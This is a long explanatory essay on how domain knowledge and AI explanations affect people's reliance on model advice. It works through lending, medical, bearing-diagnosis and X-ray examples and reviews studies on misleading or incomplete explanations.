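Domain knowledge could reduce over-reliance because it lets people check advice against a source other than the model that produced it. A feature attribution comes from that same model, so it leaves out any important fact about an applicant that the model lacks.

Suppose the bank earns $3,000 on a loan that is repaid in full and loses $7,000 on one that ends in default. On average, it makes money only if the risk of default is below 3,000 / (3,000 + 7,000), or 0.30. The applicant's predicted risk is 0.34, so the AI advises the officer to refuse. The expected result of lending would be a loss of $400:

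0.66 × $3,000 − 0.34 × $7,000 = −$400

The officer knows that a debt matters less if it is about to end. She looks at the credit report and finds that $900 of the applicant's $2,700 monthly debt payments go on a car loan that finishes next month. The debt ratio will then be 1,800 / 6,000, or 30 percent, which is the average. In the linear model from the first section, the ratio's contribution drops from +0.09 to zero and the predicted risk drops to 0.25. Lending now has an expected profit of $500:

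0.75 × $3,000 − 0.25 × $7,000 = $500

The attribution helped by drawing her attention to the debt ratio. But she needed to know something about lending to ask when the debts would end, and the answer came from the credit report.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) generalized this reasoning in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argued that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's recommendation. In their view, how faithfully the explanation describes the model's reasoning is largely irrelevant to making those decisions, though it may matter for finding faults in the model.

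Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI answers whether there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and highlights the route it has found. Finding a route can take a long search, but a person can check the highlighted one by following it. Fok and Weld compared this with NP-complete problems in computer science, which seem to take very long to solve even though a proposed solution is quick to check. Even in a maze, the check can't always show whether the AI's answer is right. If the highlighted route runs through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another route may still exist.

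A person who can quickly check the AI's answers can accept the good ones and spend time only on the bad ones. The person and the AI together can then do better than either would alone, which researchers call *complementary performance*. If the person alone is right 70 percent of the time and the AI 90 percent, the two together must be right more than 90 percent of the time to meet this standard. The person can reach 90 percent just by accepting every answer, so an explanation that only made them accept more answers would seem to have improved their decisions.

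Fok and Weld collected results on 29 tasks from earlier studies and judged that the explanations in 24 of them, including a lending task with feature attributions, did not let people verify the AI's recommendation. None of the 24 showed complementary performance that clearly came from the explanations. In three of them, people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The explanations in the other five tasks, a maze and several kinds of question answering, did allow verification, and all five tasks showed complementary performance.

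Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, which makes the perfect split between 24 and five less impressive than it looks. The tasks also differed in more than their explanations, since a maze has a definite answer on the page and a loan decision does not. The table therefore supports their theory but does not show that verification caused the difference. An experiment could test this by keeping the task the same and changing only whether the explanation lets people check the AI's answer.

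When a question is about the domain itself, domain knowledge fully meets Fok and Weld's condition that an explanation let people verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI recommends a blood pressure target for a patient with diabetes and shows the relevant sentence from a current guideline. The doctor can read the sentence and see whether the target matches. Fok and Weld give a similar example, in which a passage from a trusted source lets people check the answer to a factual question.

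By contrast, no fact available today can confirm whether a particular borrower will repay. Even after the officer's correction, about 25 of every 100 applicants with a risk of 0.25 will default. If this borrower is one of them, researchers who score advice by outcomes would count "lend" as wrong, although it was the sensible choice. Fok and Weld therefore distinguish *outcome-graded reliance*, which is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right, from *strategy-graded reliance*, which is appropriate if following the advice was a good policy given what the person could know.

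Domain knowledge in lending can therefore expose a missing or mistaken fact, such as a debt that is about to end, but not bad luck. If Dikmen and Burns's participants did become better at recognising wrong advice, at least some of the assistant's errors must have come from something other than bad luck and shown signs that a non-expert could learn to spot.

People also bring some knowledge of their own. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* found, in a lending pilot with 121 online participants who were not required to have loan expertise, that people followed right advice more often than wrong advice even without explanations. Everyday experience with money most likely lets people judge some loans for themselves. A study of domain explanations has to show an improvement on this baseline, so it needs a group that receives only the AI's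 advice.

### Attributions without added domain knowledge

Later work suggests what can happen when people receive an attribution but no outside check. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, and showed some of them feature attributions. They recorded each person's judgement before and after the AI's advice. Switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one was a *negative consultation*, and switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one was a *positive consultation*.

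The attributions made the AI seem more transparent, and this had two opposing effects on negative consultations. Greater transparency was directly associated with fewer of them, as one would expect if people were examining the advice more carefully. But it also went with a stronger belief in the AI's competence and a tendency to hold the AI responsible for the decision, and both of these went with more negative consultations. The net result depends on the sizes of the two effects:

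total effect = direct effect + effect through trust and responsibility

In an invented example, if closer examination prevented six negative consultations per 100 opportunities but trust and responsibility added nine, people would make three more of these errors than without the attributions. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable pattern for positive consultations, so the extra trust did not bring a matching gain when the AI was right.

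The finding about trust needs some caution because the researchers decided who saw attributions but could only measure how much each person trusted the AI. People who trust an AI may differ from others in ways that also lead them to follow it, such as being less sure of their own judgement about prices.

Attributions raised trust in Matschak and colleagues' experiment, and some of that trust was associated with following wrong advice. In Dikmen and Burns's lending experiment, domain knowledge lowered trust, and people followed wrong advice less. One possible reason is that an attribution makes the AI look competent by showing that it had reasons, while domain knowledge shows people what good reasons would be. The two experiments used different tasks and systems, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

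### Showing clinicians the medical literature

Doctors strongly need an independent check on AI recommendations. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians made substantially worse decisions when an AI gave them wrong recommendations, and often could not reliably tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Explanations of the AI often raised trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

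Qian Yang and colleagues tried a different kind of explanation in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023). "A doctor's primary job is not to learn how AI works," Yang said. The team first studied how clinicians check each other's suggestions. According to the news site Futurism, they interviewed and surveyed twelve doctors and clinical librarians and learned that medical experts who disagree turn to the research literature and weigh its merits. Newswise reported in *AI tool gains doctors trust by giving advice like a colleague* that many doctors also wanted to know whether an AI tool had been through clinical trials. Such tools usually have not.

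Several of the researchers, including Yang, had already worked on a system for supplying literature to clinicians. *Clinical Evidence Engine* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) described it as a proof of concept for decision support in any clinical field. For the new prototype, the researchers used the 2020 language model GPT-3 to find and summarise research relevant to an AI's suggestion. They tried it with clinicians from three disease areas.

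The diabetes dashboard described earlier found guideline passages by the name of a diagnosis. Yang and colleagues' prototype instead searches for evidence about the suggestion itself, including evidence that it is weak or does not apply to the patient. A display that showed only supporting studies would make right and wrong suggestions look equally good, so it could not help a doctor choose between them.

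By Fok and Weld's standard, a doctor can only partly check an AI's suggestion against the medical literature. If the AI suggests a drug for an 80-year-old patient and the main trial enrolled nobody over 65, the doctor has a reason to doubt the suggestion. If the trial did include such patients and 60 percent of them improved, she knows the suggestion is reasonable, but not whether her patient will improve.

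Yang and colleagues called the approach promising. The sessions with clinicians also raised the risk that doctors who depend on such a tool could lose their own skills. They suggested, too, that literature could support decisions for which there is too little data to train a predictive model. This qualitative study of a prototype gives good reason to think that clinicians want this kind of evidence, but it does not show that the literature calibrates their trust, as the title proposes. Showing that would require comparing how often clinicians accept right and wrong suggestions with and without the literature.

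### When a reason for errors raises reliance

Older research on automation suggests that more knowledge doesn't always make people more careful. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they came to distrust even a reliable aid. Students who had been told why the aid might err kept more of their trust and relied on it more, whether or not it was reliable.

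Knowing why the aid might make mistakes helped people keep following a reliable aid's good advice after it made a few errors. But the same knowledge encouraged over-reliance when the aid was unreliable. This seems to contradict the idea that people who know more about possible errors will follow fewer of them.

The type of knowledge may explain the difference. Dzindolet and colleagues told students something about how the aid worked, which is AI expertise rather than domain knowledge. This information explained errors in general but did not show which answers were wrong. For example, a student who learns that an aid can mistake shadows for people can more easily forgive its past mistakes, but she still cannot tell whether the shape on the current slide is a shadow unless she could already see that.

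Domain explanations can have the same effect if they explain the AI's errors without helping people find them. Suppose the loan officer's screen carries the note "Some borrowers with heavy debts repay without difficulty, because their circumstances change." The note is true, and it gives her a plausible way to excuse the AI whenever it wrongly refuses a good customer, but it doesn't help her judge the current applicant. The note "Check whether any of these debts end within three months" draws on much the same knowledge of lending, and it would have led her to the car loan.

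## What happens when domain knowledge and the prediction disagree?

The note about debts that end soon led the loan officer to approve a loan the AI had advised her to refuse. She had good reason to, because the credit report contained a fact that the model lacked. But domain knowledge can also conflict with a correct prediction or support a wrong one. What she should do depends on the kind of conflict and on how often the model and the domain knowledge are each right.

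### Four kinds of mismatch

A *mismatch* is a conflict between a domain explanation and the model's prediction, or between the domain explanation and the reasons the model used. At the invented bank, it could take these forms:

| Mismatch | Model | Domain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different outcome | Advises refusal because of a high debt ratio | Her car loan ends next month, so she can afford the new payment |
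| Different reasons | Advises refusal, mainly because her car is old | Heavy debts leave little money for a new payment |
| Opposite sign | Lowers the predicted risk of people without a checking account | People without a checking account default more often |
| Shared error | Advises refusal because of a high debt ratio | Heavy debts leave little money for a new payment, though in fact she would have repaid |

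The officer can see from the prediction alone that the outcome differs from what domain knowledge suggests. She also needs an accurate explanation of the model to notice that it used different reasons, or that a factor moved the prediction in the opposite direction from the one she would expect. A language model's narrative may hide these disagreements by replacing the model's real reason with a more familiar one.

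When the domain explanation and the prediction share an error, the user sees no conflict and may take their agreement as confirmation. If the bank then refuses an applicant who would have repaid, it never finds out about the mistake.

### Right predictions for reasons an engineer would reject

Machine maintenance has a well-studied example of different reasons. A rolling bearing lets a shaft turn on balls that run between an inner and an outer ring. If the outer ring has a crack, every passing ball hits it and sets off a short burst of vibration. Engineers can use the shaft's speed and the bearing's dimensions to calculate how often these bursts should recur. In an invented example, balls hit the crack 75 times a second at 1,500 revolutions per minute and 45 times a second at 900. An engineer who finds bursts at the calculated rate has a physical reason to diagnose a crack.

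Neural networks can classify bearings very accurately in the laboratory without using the recurring bursts that indicate damage. *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* examined networks that classify spectrograms, which are pictures of how strong each frequency is at each moment. The researchers used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that contributed to a classification. They also removed the timing information from the spectrograms, and with it the pattern of recurring bursts, but performance hardly changed. The networks had learned the average strength of each frequency for each type of bearing. The researchers concluded that these averages depended heavily on the particular test rig, including how strongly it transmits each frequency, and were not general signs of a damaged bearing.

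A network's diagnosis could match an engineer's for every bearing on that rig, so testing accuracy there would not reveal the problem. On another machine, a crack would still cause bursts at a rate the engineer can calculate, but the frequency averages could be quite different. A difference between the engineer's reasoning and the basis for the network's diagnosis is therefore mainly a warning about future cases, and little reason to reject a diagnosis made on the original rig.

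### Comparing attributions with engineers' reasoning

*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) presents a way to measure how closely the basis for a network's predictions matches an engineer's reasoning. The networks in the study receive 16,000 raw vibration readings covering a quarter of a second. An ordinary feature attribution assigns a contribution to each reading, but an engineer cannot use the information that reading 9,412 contributed +0.003.

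Engineers work from the *envelope spectrum* instead. The envelope traces how strong the vibration is over time, and its spectrum shows how often the strong moments recur. If a bearing's balls hit a crack 75 times a second, the spectrum should have peaks at 75 Hz and at multiples such as 150 and 225 Hz.

Decker and colleagues put a conversion step in front of the trained network. This step takes an envelope spectrum, rebuilds the raw signal from it and passes the signal to the network. The envelope alone does not contain enough information to rebuild the signal, so the researchers store the remaining part (the phase of the fast oscillation inside the envelope) and hold it fixed:

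prediction = network(signal rebuilt from envelope spectrum and stored phase)

The network doesn't change and needs no retraining. But an attribution method can now treat each frequency in the envelope spectrum as an input, so the contributions refer to quantities an engineer would examine.

The researchers then calculate the share of the attribution that falls on the crack frequency and its multiples, ignoring plus and minus signs:

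informative share = attribution at crack frequency and multiples / total attribution

Suppose there are only five frequencies. The crack frequency and its double contribute 0.6 and 0.3, and the other three contribute 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. The informative share is 0.9 / 1.2, or 75 percent.

A real spectrum has thousands of frequencies, and tiny contributions from irrelevant ones can add up to a large total, so Decker and colleagues also compare the squared contributions, which gives small values less weight. In the example, the squares add up to 0.45 for the two crack frequencies and 0.03 for the rest. The ratio is 15, or about 11.8 on the decibel scale they use.

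Both measures discard the signs, so a network that treated a peak at the crack frequency as evidence of a healthy bearing would score as well as one that treated it as evidence of damage.

Decker and colleagues trained three kinds of network on healthy bearings and bearings with artificial damage, all turning at 1,500 revolutions per minute. They tested the networks on bearings with real damage from accelerated wear. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule to stand in for an engineer. It reports a fault if enough of the envelope spectrum's energy lies at the crack frequency and its multiples.

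On faults that the rule could also detect, the convolutional network (CNN) matched the engineers' reasoning best, followed by the LSTM (which processes the signal in sequence) and then the fully connected network. They ranked in the same order on genuine damage, where they found 96, 81 and 64 percent of the faults. In one recording, the CNN identified the fault mainly from the peak at the crack frequency. The fully connected network missed that fault, and its largest attributions were on unrelated peaks.

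This suggests that the match with domain knowledge could help an engineer choose among networks that all did well in training. The evidence is thin, because two measures would rank three networks in the same order by chance one time in six, and the thousands of recordings came from only 17 bearings.

A low score isn't always a bad sign either. All three networks scored much lower on faults that the rule could not detect, so they must have used other characteristics of the vibration. Engineers want a network to find those faults too, and their standard method provides no reasoning to compare with the network's.

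### When both signs are correct

The best-known example of a prediction that contradicts domain knowledge comes from a medical project in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. But according to Caruana's 2017 account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors who were asked about the rule thought it was probably a true pattern in the data.

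Hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. So the program had correctly learned who dies under the usual care. But to decide whom it could safely send home, the hospital needed to know who would die without that care, and the doctors were right about that.

Testing the model on more patient records would not have exposed the danger. The asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care, so a model that gave them a low risk would have scored well. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) called such a model good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer can reasonably want to predict what will happen under the usual care.

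The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights people can read. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.) The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received unusually intensive treatment.

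Caruana and colleagues returned to the data in 2015 with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus terms for a few pairs of inputs. A doctor can look at every curve. The asthma pattern appeared again among 14,199 patients, and the model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

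Because the terms are separate, an expert can change one without touching the others. The model adds them to a baseline score and converts the total into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A baseline score of −2.2 corresponds to a predicted risk of about 10 percent. If asthma contributes −0.3 and everything else about the patient is average, the score is −2.5 and the predicted risk is 7.6 percent. Deleting the asthma term raises the predicted risk to 10 percent, and changing it to +0.3 raises it to 13 percent.

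The doctors' knowledge justifies making the contribution positive, but not choosing a particular size, such as +0.3 or +1.3. Estimating the size from data would require records of similar patients who were sent home, and hospitals cannot ethically withhold care to produce them. Deleting the input and retraining the model might not work either, since the new model could learn much the same pattern from wheezing, which is also in the records.

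People who see an opposite sign should therefore ask how the data arose before they correct the model or the domain explanation. The German Credit model from the earlier section predicted lower risk for borrowers with a "critical" credit history. One possible reason is that the bank lent to such people only when the rest of their application was unusually strong. If so, the pattern would hold among people who got loans, but it would be dangerous to use it to assess everyone who applies.

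### How much a disagreement is worth

When the outcome is yes or no, and the domain explanation and the model point to different outcomes, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the bank's model is right on 80 percent of applications and a simple lending rule is right on 70 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the rule is no more likely to fail on cases where the model fails. Out of 100 applications, we would expect:

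| | Rule right | Rule wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The rule and the model agree on 62 applications (56 + 6), and their shared answer is right in 56 of them, or 90 percent. They disagree on the other 38, and the model is right in 24 of those, or 63 percent. The model is right 80 percent of the time overall, so the officer has good reason to be more confident than that in its answer when the rule agrees and less confident when it disagrees.

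A disagreement makes the model's advice less certain, but if she knows nothing else about the case, she should still follow the model. If she followed the rule in every disagreement, she would gain the 14 cases in which only the rule is right but lose the 24 in which only the model is right. She would then be following the rule on every application, and her accuracy would fall from 80 to 70 percent.

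Independent errors are an optimistic assumption here. The rule and the model may both use the debt ratio, and both will then misjudge an applicant whose debts are about to end. Keep their accuracies at 80 and 70 percent, but suppose they are wrong together on 15 applications out of 100 instead of six:

| | Rule right | Rule wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
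| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two now agree on 80 applications and are right in 65 of them. That is 81 percent, barely better than the model's overall 80 percent, so the officer learns almost nothing from their agreement. They disagree on only 20 applications, and the model is right in 15 of those. A domain explanation drawn from the same information as the model can therefore look like independent support while adding very little.

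### Recognising the model's weak cases

The officer can do better than the model if she knows which applicants it often gets wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants have a large debt that ends within three months. The model is right for only half of them, while the lending rule, which takes the end dates into account, is right for 90 percent. The model does better than the rule for the other 800. Overall, the model is still 80 percent accurate and the rule 70 percent.

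| | Model right | Rule right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large debt ending soon (200) | 100 | 180 | Rule |
| Everyone else (800) | 700 | 520 | Model |
| Total (1,000) | 800 | 700 | 880 |

The officer makes the correct decision 88 percent of the time if she uses the rule only for debts that end soon. If she also mistakes 200 ordinary applicants for weak cases, she loses about 45 correct decisions and drops to 83.5 percent. If she uses the rule for everyone, she is back at 70 percent. A domain explanation therefore helps only if it lets her tell weak cases from ordinary applicants.

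Decker and colleagues' results include a real case of this sort. They ran their networks and the engineering rule on 3,070 recordings made at 900 revolutions per minute, a speed that was not in the training data. About 45 percent of the recordings came from damaged bearings.

| | Share of faults found | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 58.1% | 99.4% |
| Engineering rule | 84.4% | 65.7% |

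These figures imply that the CNN classified roughly 81 percent of recordings correctly and the rule roughly 73 percent, so an engineer who always followed the rule would have done worse than one who always followed the CNN. But almost all the CNN's errors were missed faults. An engineer who knew this could accept every alarm from the CNN and consult the rule only when the CNN reported a healthy bearing.

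How much the rule would add depends on how often both miss the same fault. If they err independently among damaged bearings and among healthy ones, the rule would raise an alarm on about 1,100 of the recordings that the CNN called healthy, and around 45 percent of these would be real faults. Among the recordings where neither raised an alarm, only about 8 percent would be real faults. The engineer therefore shouldn't declare a fault whenever the rule and the CNN disagree, but the disagreements would give her a good list of bearings to inspect.

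In practice the list would probably be worse. Weak symptoms make a fault harder for both to find. Decker and colleagues also used the correct answers to choose the rule's alarm threshold separately for each dataset, and an engineer with a new machine wouldn't have those answers.

*The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment with loan evaluators, suggests that people can recognise some cases where an algorithm's recommendation is weak. Tian Lu of Arizona State University described the results in a 2026 ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already very accurate, and following it was usually sensible. Evaluators improved on it in a fairly small set of cases where its recommendation conflicted with their judgement and its stated reasons seemed to contradict each other or the application. Lu calls this "self-contradiction". To give an invented example, the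 algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant and list steady income and a clean payment record as the main reasons.

The experiment varied whether evaluators could see the algorithm's main reasons. Evaluators who saw the reasons did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to disagree on. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more borrowers who later defaulted. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, as expected from the calculation above.

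An evaluator has to know something about lending to notice that a clean payment record is an odd reason for refusal, so the result shows evaluators using domain knowledge together with a model explanation. However, an odd reason is not always an error. The asthma pattern looked self-contradictory to doctors but correctly described the records. Lu's interview gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so a bank could not use it to estimate what such overrides are worth.

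Evaluators also need information to compare with the machine's reasons. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports another field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company, in which evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both the machine's explanations and a large amount of information about applicants. The combination led them to rethink their judgements and reduced gender bias.

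Information that the model doesn't have should be especially useful, because it makes the person and the model less likely to make the same errors. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database, such as how well an owner seems to run a shop. They added less when they were averse to algorithms or mentally tired. The data come from ordinary work rather than an experiment, so officers who gather more soft information may also be better at the job in other ways.

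### True explanations of wrong predictions

When a person and an AI make the same error, a sound domain explanation can do harm. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Fool Me Once?* with 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays with an AI's suggestion, such as pneumonia, and judged whether the condition was present. The AI was right 70 percent of the time. Participants saw only the suggestion for a quarter of the images. For the rest, they also saw a written explanation, a heat map of the regions that had influenced the AI, or both.

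The model that wrote the explanations had learned from real radiology reports, so it described the kind of evidence that a radiologist would cite. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. Kayser and colleagues then named the four combinations of advice and explanation:

| | Explanation more correct | Explanation less correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Convincing | Confusing |
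| AI wrong | Misleading | Revealing |

An explanation can mislead by correctly describing a shadow in the lower left lung when the AI has named the wrong disease as its cause. A reader who finds the shadow on the image may then accept the diagnosis. Participants agreed with wrong AI advice about 10 percentage points more often when they saw a comparatively correct written explanation than when they saw no explanation.

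Across all the wrong advice, people who had only the text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who had only the heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who had both. The text also led them to accept more of the right advice that came with a poor explanation, so accuracy over all the images did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The text seems to have made people more likely to accept advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

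Combining the text with the heat map helped only when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. People given both were then 6.3 points more accurate than people given no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than people given text alone. A heat map that highlights an irrelevant part of the lung gives a doctor reason to doubt the advice, while a fluent sentence can hide the problem. When correct explanations came with wrong advice, or poor explanations with right advice, heat maps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation.

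Participants did not notice these differences. They liked the text best on average and thought the AI with heat maps was 17 percent less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier made the predictions in every condition.

### False explanations of right predictions

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) included the opposite combination, a right answer with an incorrect explanation. In the study, 136 people were asked to identify 12 birds. They first named each bird on their own, then answered again after seeing an AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was right about six birds. Three of its right answers and three of its wrong ones came with an incorrect explanation.

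Some participants saw written explanations. For one bird, the AI correctly answered "Cerulean Warbler" but mentioned a grey head, which that species doesn't have. Others saw three photographs that the system had found most similar to the bird. Morrison and colleagues counted these as correct if they showed the species the AI had named, even when the AI had named the wrong one. They also divided participants into experts and non-experts with a short identification test. The results for photographs were:

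| | Photographs match the AI's answer | Photographs don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who were wrong and switched to the AI's right answer | 56% | 40% |
| Non-experts who were wrong and switched to the AI's right answer | 91% | 65% |
| Experts who were right and rejected the AI's wrong answer | 29% | 57% |
| Non-experts who were right and rejected the AI's wrong answer | 4% | 6% |

Photographs that didn't match the AI's prediction made people less willing to accept it when it was right. The drop was clear for non-experts but statistically weak for experts. When the AI was wrong, mismatched photographs helped experts, who kept their own right answer about twice as often. But three matching photographs of the wrong species could lead experts to abandon a right answer, much as a correct description of a shadow misled doctors in the study by Kayser and colleagues.

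The experts' success with mismatched photographs may not have come only from a feeling that something didn't fit. In about 60 percent of the cases where both the AI's answer and the photographs were wrong by the study's definition, the photographs showed the species actually in the picture. These photographs were poor explanations of the AI's answer, but they gave experts good evidence about the bird.

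Written explanations had less effect on switching. Non-experts who were initially wrong switched to the AI's right answer 89 percent of the time when the explanation was correct and 86 percent when it was incorrect, which suggests that few of them could tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. The AI's tone, whether certain or hesitant, made no measurable difference either.

Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) also paired correct advice with misleading explanations, this time in logic puzzles, and found that the explanations influenced participants' decisions. They call this the "XAI halo effect".

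A person who accepts a right answer for a false reason may make an error later. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this with 160 people who classified buildings by architectural style. Participants received no help, the AI's advice alone, advice with correct explanations, or advice with incorrect ones. They then classified buildings without the AI.

People who had received incorrect explanations of correct advice did worse on their own, and their descriptions of how to do the task contained flawed reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect. The incorrect explanations had also lowered accuracy while people were still working with the AI. For example, an AI might correctly label a church Gothic but give its round arches as the reason. Someone who learned from this to look for round arches would later label Romanesque churches Gothic.

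These experiments tested how well people did the task. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that such work doesn't establish whether an explanation's correctness affects people's understanding of the AI. The paper also reviews findings on trust, which are mixed. In some studies, explanations raised trust even when they were incorrect, while in others, nonsensical or largely incorrect explanations lowered it.

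The later errors matter most where people learn a job from the AI's explanations. Suppose a trainee at the bank reads a hundred correct recommendations to refuse a loan, each accompanied by the false claim that short credit histories come from recent moves to the country. Because the recommendations were correct, the bank's figures for those loans show nothing wrong. But the trainee may still apply the false claim when she later assesses an applicant without the AI.

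## How do people misread explanations and domain knowledge that are incomplete?

The trainee made mistakes because the explanations she learned from were false. People can also reach false conclusions from an accurate explanation if they infer more from it than its scope supports.

Suppose the invented bank shows applicants a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to approve their loan. A minus sign now counts against the applicant, whereas in the earlier examples it lowered her predicted risk. One applicant sees "open credit accounts −6" and decides to open more accounts. Whether that helps depends on how the model treats the number of accounts, which might look like this:

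| Open accounts | Contribution to the approval score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −6 |
| 3 | +4 |
| 6 | −6 |

An applicant with one account and an applicant with six can both see an attribution of −6 for their number of accounts. The first would gain ten points by opening two more accounts, and the second by closing three. The attribution compares each applicant with an average applicant and doesn't show what happens when the number of accounts changes.

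In the linear model from the first section, a reader could work out whether lowering the debt ratio would raise or lower the predicted risk. If the ratio is above average and raises the prediction, its weight must be positive, so lowering the ratio lowers the prediction. But the applicant cannot tell from the screen whether the model is linear.

Some people read feature attributions as advice. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for non-technical users, all participants intuitively understood feature attributions. One participant, thinking about improving her health, said the attributions show the most important factors, "so you could target the biggest factors". She assumed that the factors cause the outcome.

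### Easy explanations mislead more

The explanations that people understand most easily may also mislead them most. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of a simple model, either a logistic regression or a decision tree. Anyone can inspect how such models work, so the researchers could be sure the explanations were accurate. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and another that it left open.

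Participants best understood feature importance and pictures showing which inputs lead to which prediction, but they also drew the most unsupported conclusions from them. *Counterfactuals*, which give the smallest changes that would alter the outcome, and diagrams of the model's structure were harder to understand but less misleading. Participants who misread an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. A designer who chose explanations based on how clear users found them, or how sure users felt, could therefore choose the most misleading ones.

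### Filling gaps with assumptions

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) investigated how these misreadings arise by interviewing nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. A neural network with six inputs scored how likely a bank was to approve a higher card limit, and gave an applicant called Alex a score of 31. Participants saw three explanations of this score in turn: a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Each curve shows how Alex's score would change if one input changed and the others stayed the same.

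The interviewers asked four questions about each explanation, and no single explanation contained the answers to all four. The table shows how many of the nine participants answered with an assumption the explanation did not support.

| Question | Attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs affected Alex's score most? | Supported | 7 | 9 |
| Did this input help or hurt? | Supported | 4 | 6 |
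| Would raising this input raise the score? | 4 | 1 | Supported |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 | Supported | Supported |

Participants usually understood the information they were given, but when it didn't include the answer, they rarely said so. One looked at three negative contributions and reasoned, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". Seven assumed that the inputs in a counterfactual must be the most important ones. Others ranked inputs by the steepness of their ICE curves. This ranking can be badly wrong, because Alex's payment record could have a steep curve and still contribute nothing to his score if his record is average. All nine assumed that Alex's curves would hold for other applicants.

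The table may understate the problem. Participants worked out how Alex could reach 50 by adding up the effects of changes on several ICE curves, and the researchers counted this as supported. But adding the effects gives the right answer only if the inputs don't interact, and in a neural network they may interact.

Xuan and colleagues call these explanations *leaky*, after "leaky abstractions" in software, where a programmer has to know details that a simplified tool was supposed to hide. An explanation hides the details of how a method produced it, so it can be sufficient for one question and leaky for another. A reader can find the largest contribution to Alex's score without knowing those details, but needs them to work out what happens if he closes an account.

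Participants then saw all three explanations side by side. Together, the explanations answered all four questions, but many participants kept relying on the one they had found most intuitive. One participant had ranked the inputs from the ICE curves, saw that the attribution seemed to match that ranking, and took this as confirmation that the curves could rank inputs. Another could not understand the attribution and went back to the curves.

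A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably correct the misreadings either. After reading about feature attribution, one participant still believed that the inputs in a counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot had given the right information but hadn't explained why the participant's earlier inference was wrong.

### Stating the scope and supplying what is missing

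The researchers therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. When a user asks a question, a language model identifies what she is asking and then consults a written description of the explanation on her screen, which covers the explanation's purpose, its method and the conclusions it can't support. If that explanation can't answer her question, the chatbot first explains why and then shows one that can. Ordinary programs calculate the explanations, so the language model doesn't have to produce the numbers.

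If the applicant with six accounts asked whether opening another would help, the Navigator would reply that −6 doesn't show the effect of a change, then show her the ICE curve for the number of accounts. The design follows research on *refutation texts*, which state a misconception, explain why it is wrong and give the correct alternative.

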